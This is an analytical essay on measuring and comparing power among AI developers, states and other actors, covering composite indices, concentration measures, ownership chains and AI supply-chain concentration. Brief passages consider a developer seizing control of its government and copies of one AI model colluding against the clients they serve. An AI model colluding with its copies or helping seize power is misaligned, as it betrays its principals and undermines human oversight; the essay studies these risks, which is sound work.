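Suppose a government has five goals: defending its networks, collecting taxes, enforcing its licensing rules, running hospitals and holding elections. With its main AI developer's cooperation, it has a 0.9 chance of achieving each. If the developer withdrew its software, the chances for the first three would fall to 0.3. Heitzig and Potham's formula, again with *ζ* = 2 and no discounting, gives about 2.0 bits with cooperation and 0.9 without it. If a second supplier kept those three chances at 0.7, the government would have 1.6 bits after a withdrawal.

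The difference of 1.1 bits is one way to measure the developer's power over the government, since it shows how much the developer's choice could change what the government can do. It resembles Dahl's measure but covers many goals at once. This measure is an addition to the theory of Heitzig and Potham, who did not study how one person can affect another's power.

Officials could estimate the chances by practising without the software, and would probably learn more from the practice than from the estimate. For AI products in daily use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using interaction logs to compare how often users achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. This requires knowing what each user was trying to do, which is easier for a booking system than for a finance ministry.

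A modeller would also have to decide whether a firm or government has goals of its own. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure a group's collective power by what its members could attain together. This measure suits a firm with a clear chain of command. If a president and a legislature want different things, their joint capability would overstate what either can do, so it would be better to measure them separately.

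The calculation also considers each goal separately. A government that could achieve any one of five goals, but only one, would get the same score as a government that could achieve all five together. To distinguish them, the modeller would have to add combinations of goals to the list.

The finding that withdrawal would weaken the government holds whatever weights the modeller gives these five goals, because withdrawal would not raise the government's chance of attaining any of them. The size of the loss depends on the weights. A comparison between the government and the developer is even less robust, because each can do things the other cannot, so which of them scores higher depends on the goals the modeller lists.

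## Comparing economic, military, political and informational power

Governments and AI developers are hard to rank partly because they hold different kinds of power. A developer may have more computing capacity than the state that regulates it, but the state has an army and can make law. Economists can add the value of a car factory to that of a wheat harvest because both have a price. There is no common measure for the power that comes from a vote in a legislature, a data centre or an army. A modeller who wants one figure for an actor's total power has to make up a weight for each kind, and the ranking of actors may depend on those weights.

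### Four kinds of power that convert poorly

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political power. He defined political power as the state's central regulation of a territory, separate from military power. For AI, "informational" is a more useful label than "ideological", because it also covers control over what people know.

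*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on Mann and others but splits informational power into epistemic power, which determines what counts as fact, and narrative power, which shapes how people interpret the facts. It argues that epistemic power amplifies the other kinds. A firm with good data can anticipate markets, influence which evidence a government sees and help an army choose targets. The domains are therefore not independent. A score that counts the firm's data as informational power and the resulting sales as economic power may count the same advantage twice.

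The political scientist David Baldwin argued that power resources, unlike money, convert poorly from one use to another. A state can't trade its bombers for votes on a standards committee, for example. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) cites Baldwin in rejecting any single measure of national power. He adds that combining different resources into one measure would be less of a problem if actors could easily turn one resource into another, or if a single issue dominated politics and every resource served it, but he thinks neither is true of relations between states.

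The second exception may help someone modelling AI. The single issue could be whether a developer can seize control of its government. Money, software and friendly officials could then be compared by how much each raises the developer's chance of success. The result would not show who would win a dispute about a different issue, such as tax.

Power is easier to compare within a domain than across domains, especially within the economic domain, where most things have a market value. Military power is harder to compare, and Kitchen doubts that anyone can combine naval, land, space and cyber forces into one measure without assuming what kind of fighting to expect.

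### Single scores for states

The best-known single score for a state's power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages the state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

CINC = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₆) / 6

Some aggregate measures of state power count a 10% share of the world's soldiers the same as a 10% share of its steel. According to Kitchen, scholars use such aggregates to explain broad patterns in how major powers balance against one another, and it is a mistake to read them as a state's general ability to impose its will.

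Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, objects that gross totals count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities, such as the cost of feeding, policing and protecting its people. His simple proxy for net resources is

GDP × GDP per capita = GDP² / population

China lost the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century despite having more than twice Britain's GDP and military budget, and 800,000 soldiers against the 7,000 Britain sent. On the net measure, a country with twice its rival's GDP scores lower if its population is more than four times as large, and China's population was well over ten times Britain's.

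A war chosen to illustrate a measure is weak evidence for it, but Beckley also reports that net measures predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over 200 years more accurately than gross ones. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the capability ratio, which is one side's share of the two sides' combined capabilities and is usually calculated from the composite index, CINC. They found that it was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes ended. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and its improvement over guessing was an order of magnitude larger. The data therefore contained useful information that was lost by weighting the components equally. The new score may still predict many disputes wrongly, because the capability ratio's improvement over guessing was so small.

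A measure of power is not necessarily wrong when it fails to predict the outcome of a dispute, because a powerful state can lack commitment or use its resources badly. Kitchen points out that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to achieve its goals in the war. But if no outcome could count against a measure, nobody could test it. It seems reasonable to require that the side with the higher score win clearly more often than chance over many disputes.

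Net measures have their own weaknesses. Kitchen reports that a statistical revision in 2014 raised Nigeria's GDP by 89%. Because Beckley's formula squares GDP, the revision would have multiplied Nigeria's measured power by about 3.6.

The size of a lead can also depend on how a measure subtracts costs. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter on measuring state power, describes "surplus domestic product", which is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population at bare subsistence. In an invented example, one country has a GDP of 100 and 100 people, another has a GDP of 50 and 10 people, and subsistence costs 0.6 per person. The smaller country leads by 44 to 40 on surplus domestic product, but by 250 to 100 on Beckley's formula. A modeller asking whether the lead is large enough to coerce someone would reach different conclusions from the two measures.

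Indices of national AI capacity agree with one another better than this, but their agreement may not mean much. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared an index of governments' readiness for AI with four related measures. The consistency score (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.93 out of a possible 1, but some of the agreement is unsurprising because the measures overlap in what they count. The researchers also tested whether changes in readiness came before better digital government, and found small, statistically uncertain effects. They conclude that readiness indicates latent capacity, and they treat international power as separate.

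Other components give very different results. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in the trade press, describes the United States as dominant in frontier AI and computing but ranks it only tenth for the AI economy as a whole.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index designed to avoid several of these problems. They repeat Baldwin's warnings against reducing power to a single number or to resources such as money. They consider only "power over", a relation between two actors, so they see no point in a single absolute figure for a company's power over everyone else.

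For each pair of actors A and B, the index would describe A's power over B and B's power over A separately. Each description is a vector, or ordered list:

power of A over B = (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

- The bases are A's power resources, such as data or money.
- The means are the ways A can use them, such as passing a law or funding research.
- The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
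- The degree is how far A changes the probability of each of those actions, as in Dahl's formula.
- The costs are what the attempt costs A and what it costs B.

Suppose a technology company funds a university's AI laboratory. The base of the company's power is money, and the means is the grant, which is also the company's cost. The scope is the laboratory's choice of research topics. If the grant raises the chance that the laboratory chooses a topic the company likes from, say, 0.2 to 0.6, the degree of power is the difference, 0.4. The laboratory would lose its funding if it refused to work on such a topic.

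The paper describes the last entry inconsistently, once as the cost to B of refusing and once as the cost to B of complying. A higher cost of refusing strengthens A's position, while a higher cost of complying weakens it. Harsanyi meant the cost of refusing, and anyone who builds the index would need to use that definition.

Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors:

| Group | Some of its bases | Some of its means |
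|---|---|---|
| Academia | Its position in education and research | Training AI researchers, shaping peer review, setting scientific priorities |
| Civil society | Data, public attention, policy expertise | Audits, lawsuits, advocacy, help in setting standards |
| Technology sector | Money, data, computing capacity, models, expertise | Hiring academics, funding research, influencing AI law |
| Government | The ability to buy AI | Laws, regulation, norms and standards |

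Four groups have 12 one-way relations, so the index would have 72 entries. The groups are broad, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the technology sector could be split into ten actors, which would make 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries. The index does not include AI systems as actors. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues include some of them, alongside people, the state and enterprises, arguing that others already have to adjust their behaviour to what these systems do.

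Kim and colleagues recommend using a variant of the Delphi method to fill in the details. In this method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each. The organisers would recruit people from all four groups, first through their own contacts and then more widely to correct the resulting bias. An opening round would test whether the idea is sound. Later rounds would settle the list of actors, the indicators for each dimension, the sources of data and how to deal with gaps, continuing until the answers stopped changing. The organisers would then propose an index and ask participants to comment on it. Anonymity matters more than usual because some participants would have power over others. For example, a charity's representative might not contradict one from a large technology company in open discussion.

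The finished index would include a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relation and a written report on what the numbers leave out. Kim and colleagues think governments should have more power than companies to make regulations, so the aim would not be to eliminate every disparity.

Kim and colleagues compute no values for their index, and none appear to have been published by October 2026. A handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre divides building an index into ten steps, and their paper focuses on the first, developing a theoretical framework. The remaining steps include choosing data, filling gaps, putting indicators on a common scale, weighting them and testing how far the results depend on those choices.

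Even so, Kim and colleagues say that the biggest disparities are between the technology sector and the other groups. They infer this from cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are changes in the bases of power, and two of them could help a university as much as a company. The claim may well be true, but it relies on inferring power from resources, the practice that the index is supposed to replace.

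Adding up the six dimensions would also count some influence more than once. For example, the company's money pays for the grant, which changes the laboratory's choices, so a total that included bases, means and degree would count the same influence three times. Degree and cost are probably the most useful dimensions for a modeller, and the bases mainly help to explain them.

### How the average can decide who leads

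Suppose a modeller scores two actors from 0 to 1 in two domains. Actor X gets 0.8 and 0.2, and actor Y gets 0.4 and 0.5 (all scores from here on are invented). Their arithmetic means are (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50 and (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, so X leads. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two scores, is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40 for X and √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.45 for Y, so Y leads.

The arithmetic and geometric means differ in how far strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. With an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in one domain always cancels a loss of 0.1 in the other. With a geometric mean, proportional changes cancel, so doubling one score makes up for halving the other. X's weakness in the second domain therefore lowers its overall score more under the geometric mean.

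Who leads also depends on the weights. If the first domain has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, X leads on the arithmetic mean when *w* is above 0.43 and on the geometric mean when *w* is above 0.57. Between these values, the ranking depends on which mean is used.

The ranking of X and Y can even depend on a third actor. Suppose each score is proportional to the actor's share of a world total, like the components of CINC, and a newcomer doubles the total in the first domain. X and Y keep everything they had, but their scores there fall to 0.4 and 0.2, and Y overtakes X on the arithmetic mean.

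| Method | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.45 | X |
| Arithmetic mean, weight of 0.4 on the first domain | 0.44 | 0.46 | Y |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights, after the newcomer arrives | 0.30 | 0.35 | Y |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.45 | Y |
| Geometric mean, equal weights, after the newcomer arrives | 0.28 | 0.32 | Y |

The geometric mean is safer in this respect, because halving everyone's score in one domain cannot change the order. But it is very sensitive to small differences between scores near zero, and most AI developers have military scores near zero. A developer that scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.01 in the military one has a geometric mean of 0.29. If the military score were 0.001, the mean would be 0.16. Nobody could measure a private company's military power accurately enough to distinguish 0.01 from 0.001, yet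 the difference nearly halves its total. A military score of 0 would reduce the total to 0, however much economic power the company had.

The geometric mean is a better way to combine the four kinds of power when a shortage of one would stop an actor from doing anything important, while the arithmetic mean is more suitable when the actor can hire or buy what it lacks. The modeller therefore has to judge how easily an actor can convert one kind of power into another before choosing a mean.

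### Choosing weights, or doing without them

The most common solution is to ask experts for the weights. Experts can consider things that no dataset records, such as how much a ministry depends on one supplier, and readers can dispute the weights because they are stated openly. However, experts may misunderstand what the weights mean. The weights in an arithmetic mean determine how much of one kind of power makes up for a loss of another, so an expert who weights military power as "twice as important" as economic power is also agreeing that a gain of 0.1 in military power makes up for a loss of 0.2 in economic power. It would be better to ask experts about this trade-off directly.

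Panels can also be unbalanced. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Delphi study of AI governance with 29 European experts, few of them from industry. Such a panel might weight economic power quite differently from a panel of executives. An index mostly reflects the choice of panellists if a second, equally qualified panel would reverse its ranking.

Weights fitted to past outcomes, as in Carroll and Kenkel's score, can be tested by fitting them to some disputes and checking how well they predict the rest. If the score does well on the disputes used for fitting and badly on the others, the weights reflect chance features of the first group. The record also contains only disputes that took place. A state so strong that nobody challenges it adds no cases, though it may be the most powerful of all. There is no long record of AI developers trying to overpower governments, and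 weights fitted to military disputes may not apply to a dispute over licensing.

A modeller can instead estimate conversion rates explicitly, as the amount of one resource an actor needs to get a certain result in another domain. Suppose a developer spends 10 on lobbying, which raises its chance of winning a contract worth 100 by 0.2. The developer has converted money into political influence, which brings back 20 on average. In a currency market, traders would soon compete such a profit away. Here only a developer with access to the relevant minister can make the trade, and one without access would lose its 10.

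A conversion rate depends on who is converting the resource as well as on the resource itself. An overview by NBR, an American institute that studies Asia, similarly says that how well a country converts raw materials into physical and social products matters almost as much as the resources themselves.

A modeller can check each explicit rate separately, for example against what earlier lobbying achieved, but the rates rarely stay constant. The second 10 spent on the same minister may achieve nothing, so a model that multiplies a large budget by a rate estimated from small donations will overstate the donor's power. Forecasts that get worse as the sums get larger are a warning sign of this problem.

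The last option is to rank one actor above another only if it is at least as strong in every domain and stronger in at least one. This partial ranking needs no weights. It does not rank X against Y, but it would place an actor with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 above both, as would either mean with any positive weights. The method resembles Oberman's way of ranking positions by the futures available from each.

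Ranking one actor above another only when it leads in every domain leaves many pairs unranked. If scores in different domains were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen actors would lead in every domain half the time with two domains, but only one time in eight with four. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, the pairs that matter most for AI, such as a rich developer and a well-armed state, are likely to stay unranked. If the method ranks too few pairs to answer any of the questions people ask, it is not useful in practice, even if every ranking it gives is correct.

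Partial agreement about weights can settle some comparisons that would otherwise be left open. If everyone accepts that the first domain deserves a weight of between 0.6 and 0.8, X leads Y on both means throughout that range, so nobody has to agree on the exact figure. For most purposes this seems the best compromise, because experts need to give only a range, which they can plausibly do, and readers can see which comparisons depend on a disputed judgement.

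### Missing data and secrecy

All of these methods assume that the modeller has the scores. Even for CINC, which uses ordinary national statistics, the sources are uneven. About 95% of the energy figures have an identifiable source, but only 44% of the iron and steel figures come directly from an identifiable source, and the military figures have no quality codes.

The simplest way to handle missing data is to drop incomplete cases, as Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues did, leaving about 149 of 193 countries. Most of the excluded countries were very small or in conflict, but some indices also left out North Korea for lack of reliable data. Dropping incomplete cases is reasonable in a study of AI readiness, but in a study of concentrated power it could remove the actors with the most to hide.

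Researchers often use something they can observe as a substitute for something they can't. Kitchen warns that spending, one of the most common substitutes, measures inputs rather than outputs. Military budgets rise with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement, none of which makes an army stronger. Spending on AI has the same defect, since a developer that wastes half its computing budget would look as powerful as one that spends the same amount well. Even accurate figures can mislead if officials start to pursue them for their own sake, as when the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara used enemy body counts to judge progress in Vietnam.

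Secrecy is a worse problem than ordinary missing data because the actor chooses what to conceal. A developer may use an unreleased model internally, and a state may hide a cyber weapon because disclosure would make it useless. Either might also exaggerate its capabilities to deter a rival. Filling such gaps with an average assumes that the hidden values are typical, which we have reason to doubt when actors choose what to hide.

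A modeller can instead work out how large the hidden value would have to be to change the ranking. If Y's second score is secret, Y overtakes X when that score is above 0.6 using the arithmetic mean, or above 0.4 using the geometric mean. An inspector or intelligence analyst then only has to find out whether the score is above the threshold, and may be able to do so without learning everything Y wants to conceal.

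### When AI changes the conversion rates

Any set of weights reflects how much each resource mattered when the weights were chosen. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis, 2000) starts from the suspicion that postindustrial society had changed the traditional bases of national power and therefore the value of the usual indices. CINC still gives a sixth of its weight to iron and steel. AI could make other components obsolete too. A state that replaced half its soldiers with better autonomous weapons would score lower on personnel even though its army had become stronger.

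Suppose a developer has 100 units of money and no weapons, and a state has 30 units of military capability. If each unit of money buys 0.1 units of military capability, the developer could acquire only 10, too few to threaten the state. If AI-designed weapons and automated factories raise the rate to 0.4, it could acquire 40. The developer could outmatch the state once the rate passes 0.3, but an index with fixed weights would show no change, because the developer is no richer and still has no weapons.

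Computing capacity may also be easier to convert into other kinds of power than older resources are. The same data centre could run drug research one week and an influence campaign or a cyber attack the next, while a steelworks can't be switched between such different uses. Baldwin's objection would then apply less to the data centre's owner than to everyone else, and a lead in one domain would spread to others more quickly. It is uncertain how far this would go, because computing capacity doesn't give its owner the right to command an army or sign a law.

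Net measures would also become less accurate if AI systems did people's work and a ruler felt free to neglect the population. Beckley's formula lowers a country's score for having many people, because a state has to feed and protect them. A ruler who neglected them would avoid much of that spending, so the formula would understate the ruler's resources when they were most dangerous.

Governments deliberately make it harder to convert money into political or military power by banning bribery, vote-buying and private armies. Repealing one of these bans, or using AI to get around it, could make rich actors much more powerful even if nobody's resources changed. A government that tracked only developers' revenue and computing capacity would miss this, so it should also track what those resources can buy, for example by testing how much it costs to change votes or break into a defended network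 with current AI systems.

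## Turning measurements of power into a measure of concentration

A concentration index reduces all the actors' power scores to a single number. An analyst can then ask whether power is more concentrated this year than last, or among chipmakers than among AI developers. The common indices use shares, which are each actor's score divided by the total, so no score can be negative. Votes, chips and Banzhaf indices meet this condition. Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits, which can be negative, so an analyst would have to undo the logarithm before calculating shares.

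### Four indices

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the actors' squared shares. It is 1 if one actor has everything and 1/*n* if *n* actors have equal shares. Competition authorities usually multiply it by 10,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 on this scale as highly concentrated, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain (Akimitsu, 2026).

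The four most common indices each measure a different aspect of concentration. In the formulas, *p*ᵢ is actor *i*'s share and *n* is the number of actors.

| Index | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ² | If we pick two units of the total at random, how likely is it that one actor holds both? |
| Effective number of actors | 1 / HHI | How many equal actors would be this concentrated? |
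| Top-*k* share | Sum of the *k* largest shares | How much do the few largest actors hold between them? |
| Gini coefficient | Sum of \|*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ\| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2*n* | How far are the actors from equality? |

Suppose two states each own half of the world's AI chips. The HHI is 0.5, the effective number is 2, and the Gini coefficient is 0 because the two shares are equal. If the modeller adds 188 states with no chips, the HHI and the effective number stay the same, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.99.

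The Gini coefficient is therefore the only one of the four that depends on how many actors have nothing, which matters if the worry is that most people will lose power. But it distinguishes poorly between small elites of different sizes. If 80 million of the world's eight billion people shared all power equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.99. If one person had all the power, it would be almost exactly 1, whereas the effective number would fall from 80 million to one.

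### When one vote changes control

The three AI developers on the joint body held 50, 49 and 1 of 100 votes, and a proposal needed 51. The HHI of their votes is

0.50² + 0.49² + 0.01² ≈ 0.490

If one vote moves from B to A, the HHI barely changes (0.51² + 0.48² + 0.01² ≈ 0.491). An analyst who tracked only the HHI would therefore miss that A can now decide everything alone.

The same formula gives a very different result for power. The Banzhaf shares, which are based on how often each developer is critical, were 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 before the move, so the HHI was 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. After the move, the shares were 1, 0 and 0, so the HHI rose to 1.

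| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | HHI of votes | HHI of Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 | 0.481 | 0.333 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 51 | 0.490 | 0.44 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 51 | 0.491 | 1 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 52 | 0.490 | 0.5 |

Other indices of votes would also barely change when A gains its 51st vote. The largest share rises from 50% to 51%, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.327 to 0.333. An index of resources can miss a shift in control because control may depend on a threshold that the index does not include. It can also rise when power has not changed. If A then reached 90 votes and B fell to 9, the HHI of votes would jump to 0.82, even though A already had all the power with 51.

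A modeller who knows the rule should therefore calculate power first and then concentration. Even then, the top-*k* share can understate the power of voters who act together. A and B start with a combined Banzhaf share of 0.8, but they would win every vote if they always voted together.

The thresholds are harder to find outside committees. For example, nobody knows how much computing capacity a state would need to defend its networks without help from its main AI developer. If a state's capacity falls from just above that level to just below it, the state loses this ability, but an index of chip ownership worldwide will barely change.

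### Laboratories, chief executives and states

Every index also depends on whom the modeller counts as one actor. Suppose three AI laboratories are equally powerful, and each needs the agreement of ten people, including its chief executive, to make decisions. If loyal AI systems of the kind Stead and Hobbs describe then let each chief executive decide without the other nine, the number of people whose agreement is needed falls from 30 to three, but the HHI by laboratory stays at 1/3.

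The same applies to a state and its ruler. It seems reasonable to treat a group as one actor for a particular decision if somebody can commit the whole group and the rest would comply. Whether a group counts as one actor may then vary with the decision. Suppose a president can send the army abroad but can't raise taxes without the legislature. The president is then the relevant actor in a war, but only one of several in a dispute over tax.

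Counting by country instead of by firm can reverse the conclusion. Akimitsu put the HHI of organisations that release frontier AI models at around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. When he grouped the same kind of data by country, the index was 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, because nearly all the developers were American or Chinese. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, so it may change a good deal. Both measures are legitimate, but the country figure describes power only to the extent that the American and Chinese governments can direct their developers.

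### Owners and users of computing capacity

Measured concentration also depends on whether computing capacity is credited to the cloud provider that owns it or the customer that rents it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in these figures because Epoch credits rented capacity to the cloud provider.

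They are much more prominent in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates the capacity that five American developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
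| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google owned roughly 5 million, but DeepMind, its AI laboratory, could not use many of them because Google rented them to other firms or needed them for other products. The user of compute can also change quickly while the owner stays the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, one of its rivals.

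The HHI calculated from these estimates also depends heavily on the total used to calculate shares. If the five developers are the whole market, the median figures give an HHI of about 2,220, well above the American threshold. But Epoch tentatively put the world's working AI capacity at around 16 million units, of which the five used 38%. Measured against that total, they contribute only about 325 to the HHI.

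Whether the owner or the user of computing hardware has more power depends on what each could do if they had a dispute. A cloud provider can decline to renew a contract, and a developer with several providers can move its work to another. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed deals with Amazon and Google, so it probably depends less on any one of them than a developer with only one provider would.

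### How control can exceed ownership

Suppose a founder owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a cloud firm, which owns 51% of an AI laboratory. A majority shareholder can appoint each company's board, so the founder controls the laboratory. But the founder is entitled to only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, of the laboratory's profits.

Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, review the methods researchers use to follow such chains. One of them, network control value, adds up everything an owner controls directly or through other companies:

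*N*ᵢ = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ(*v*ⱼ + *N*ⱼ)

Here *N*ᵢ is the control value of owner *i*, *v*ⱼ is the value of company *j*'s own business, and *C*ᵢⱼ is the degree to which *i* controls *j*. Suppose *C* is 1 for a majority stake and 0 otherwise, and the businesses of the holding company, the cloud firm and the laboratory are worth 5, 20 and 100. The cloud firm then controls 100, the holding company controls 20 + 100 = 120, and the founder controls 5 + 120 = 125. If *C* is instead the actual stake of 0.51, the same formula gives 21 for the founder, the value of the founder's shares.

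Someone who wanted control of the laboratory could therefore pay 51 for a majority of its shares, or 21 for the founder's stake in the holding company. Some of the methods in the review search a whole network for the cheapest route to control. Abeltino and colleagues caution that these methods leave out takeover rules, antitrust law and resistance from other owners, any of which could block that route.

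According to the review, a 2011 study by Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston used a measure of control to find that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, controlled companies with nearly 80% of the operating revenue of all transnational corporations. Most of the 737 were large financial firms in a densely connected core. When companies own shares in one another, the formula can count the same control many times, so Vitali and her colleagues subtracted the repeated counts. In 2018 Emiliano Brancaccio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of shareholders controlled over 80% of the capital of listed companies.

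The percentages sound more dramatic than they should, partly because they depend on how many tiny shareholders the data include. Adding another 120,000 people with one share each would halve the 0.6% without changing anyone's control. Also, unless the 737 owners act together, their combined share shows only that a few hundred firms matter far more than everybody else. Many of these firms may disagree with one another or hold shares for clients who have no wish to run a company.

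The threshold for control also matters. Another method in the review traces ownership upwards and counts any stake above a fixed level, such as 20%, as control. A chain of three stakes of just over 20% each would make somebody the ultimate controller of a laboratory while entitling them to less than 1% of its profits. That owner may well be in charge if the other shares are spread among many small holders, but not if a rival holds 40%.

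The Network Power Index estimates how often an owner would be pivotal, in the same sense as the Shapley–Shubik index, and then follows that power through the network, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold for each stake. Network Power Flow extends it to intermediaries such as asset managers. Abeltino and colleagues rate the Network Power Index as excellent for finding ultimate controllers and Network Power Flow as excellent for measuring intermediaries, while they rate the HHI as good for controllers and poor for intermediaries. They based these ratings on their own assessment of the literature and did not run the methods against one another.

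### Copies of one AI system

Chains of shareholdings connect companies that look separate, and shared software might do the same. Suppose 100 equally large firms let AI systems run their businesses, and 60 of them use copies of the same model. If each firm is a separate actor, the HHI is 0.01. If the 60 copies are one actor, the HHI is 0.6² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364, and the effective number of actors falls from 100 to 2.7.

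Identical software is not enough to justify the higher figure, because copies that faithfully serve rival firms may bargain hard against one another. Each copy should then be counted with the firm it serves. Similar behaviour is not enough either, because the copies' behaviour can be highly concentrated without their power being concentrated. If all 60 sell the same shares after reading the same news, the market may crash without anyone having secured an outcome they favoured.

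The case for counting the copies as one is much stronger if somebody can redirect all of them. A developer that hosts the model might be able to use a single update to change what 60 firms do, especially if the firms would not notice the update or could not refuse it. For decisions the developer could change this way, an analyst should add the copies to the developer's share. The developer could not make such a change if the firms had downloaded the model and were running it themselves.

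The copies might also favour one another without anyone telling them to, in which case the AI system would itself be the actor. Researchers could test for this by giving copies instructions from competing clients and checking whether they sacrifice their clients' interests to help each other. Until someone runs this test, an analyst should probably report both 0.01 and 0.364.

Counting each AI copy separately would be most misleading inside an organisation, because a ruler served by 1,000 loyal AI systems is still a single actor.

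### Concentration along the AI supply chain

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each layer of the AI supply chain, from the models people use back to the metals in the chips. His figures are as of July 2026, though the data for some layers are from 2024 or 2025.

| Market | Counted by | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | Firm | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
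| Cloud infrastructure services | Firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory, used beside AI chips | Firm | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic | Firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips | Firm | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |
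| Cobalt refining | Country | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Gallium production | Country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.02 |

For AI chips, he had only the leading firm's share, 86%, which is enough to bound the HHI between 7,396 and 7,592. For the fabrication of the most advanced logic chips, he gives Taiwan's share, 92%.

Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated layers, models and cloud services, while the bottlenecks are earlier in the supply chain, controlled by foreign or state actors outside the jurisdiction of antitrust authorities. The figures by firm support this conclusion, since concentration rises steeply from cloud services to lithography. His comparison with minerals is weaker because he switches from counting firms to counting countries. Counted by country, frontier models score 5,539, about the same as cobalt mining at 5,562.

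The figure for models is also the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity, although Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI has around a billion users. Akimitsu acknowledges that OpenRouter is one platform and doesn't cover all use. A measure that included direct use might well push the model layer above the American threshold.

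Most of the other layers raise questions of definition too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% of cloud infrastructure services, but 58% of the capacity of very large data centres, according to CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300*. Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) reports that the operators of such centres together have 48% of all data-centre capacity, so the three firms' share of the total is probably below 30%. Stead and Hobbs say the same three control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that five companies have 71%. Meta, one of the five, has about 10%, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google can have at most about 61%.

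Nvidia's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Stead and Hobbs's figure of 83% is its share of the money spent on AI chips in one quarter. Its share of total AI computing capacity is just over 60%, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, an article in a Croatian technology magazine. Squaring these shares gives about 0.69 and 0.36, so Nvidia's contribution to the HHI is nearly twice as large when an analyst counts money instead of capacity.

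The figures also go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year. The December 2025 ranking of developers may therefore already be wrong.

### From market share to power

Even an accurate HHI measures only how a resource is distributed. Akimitsu cites economists who warn against inferring market power from concentration, because a firm may have a large share by being better than its rivals. If its customers could easily switch, that would limit what the firm could demand. He thinks this objection largely doesn't apply to his layers because their inputs have few ready substitutes.

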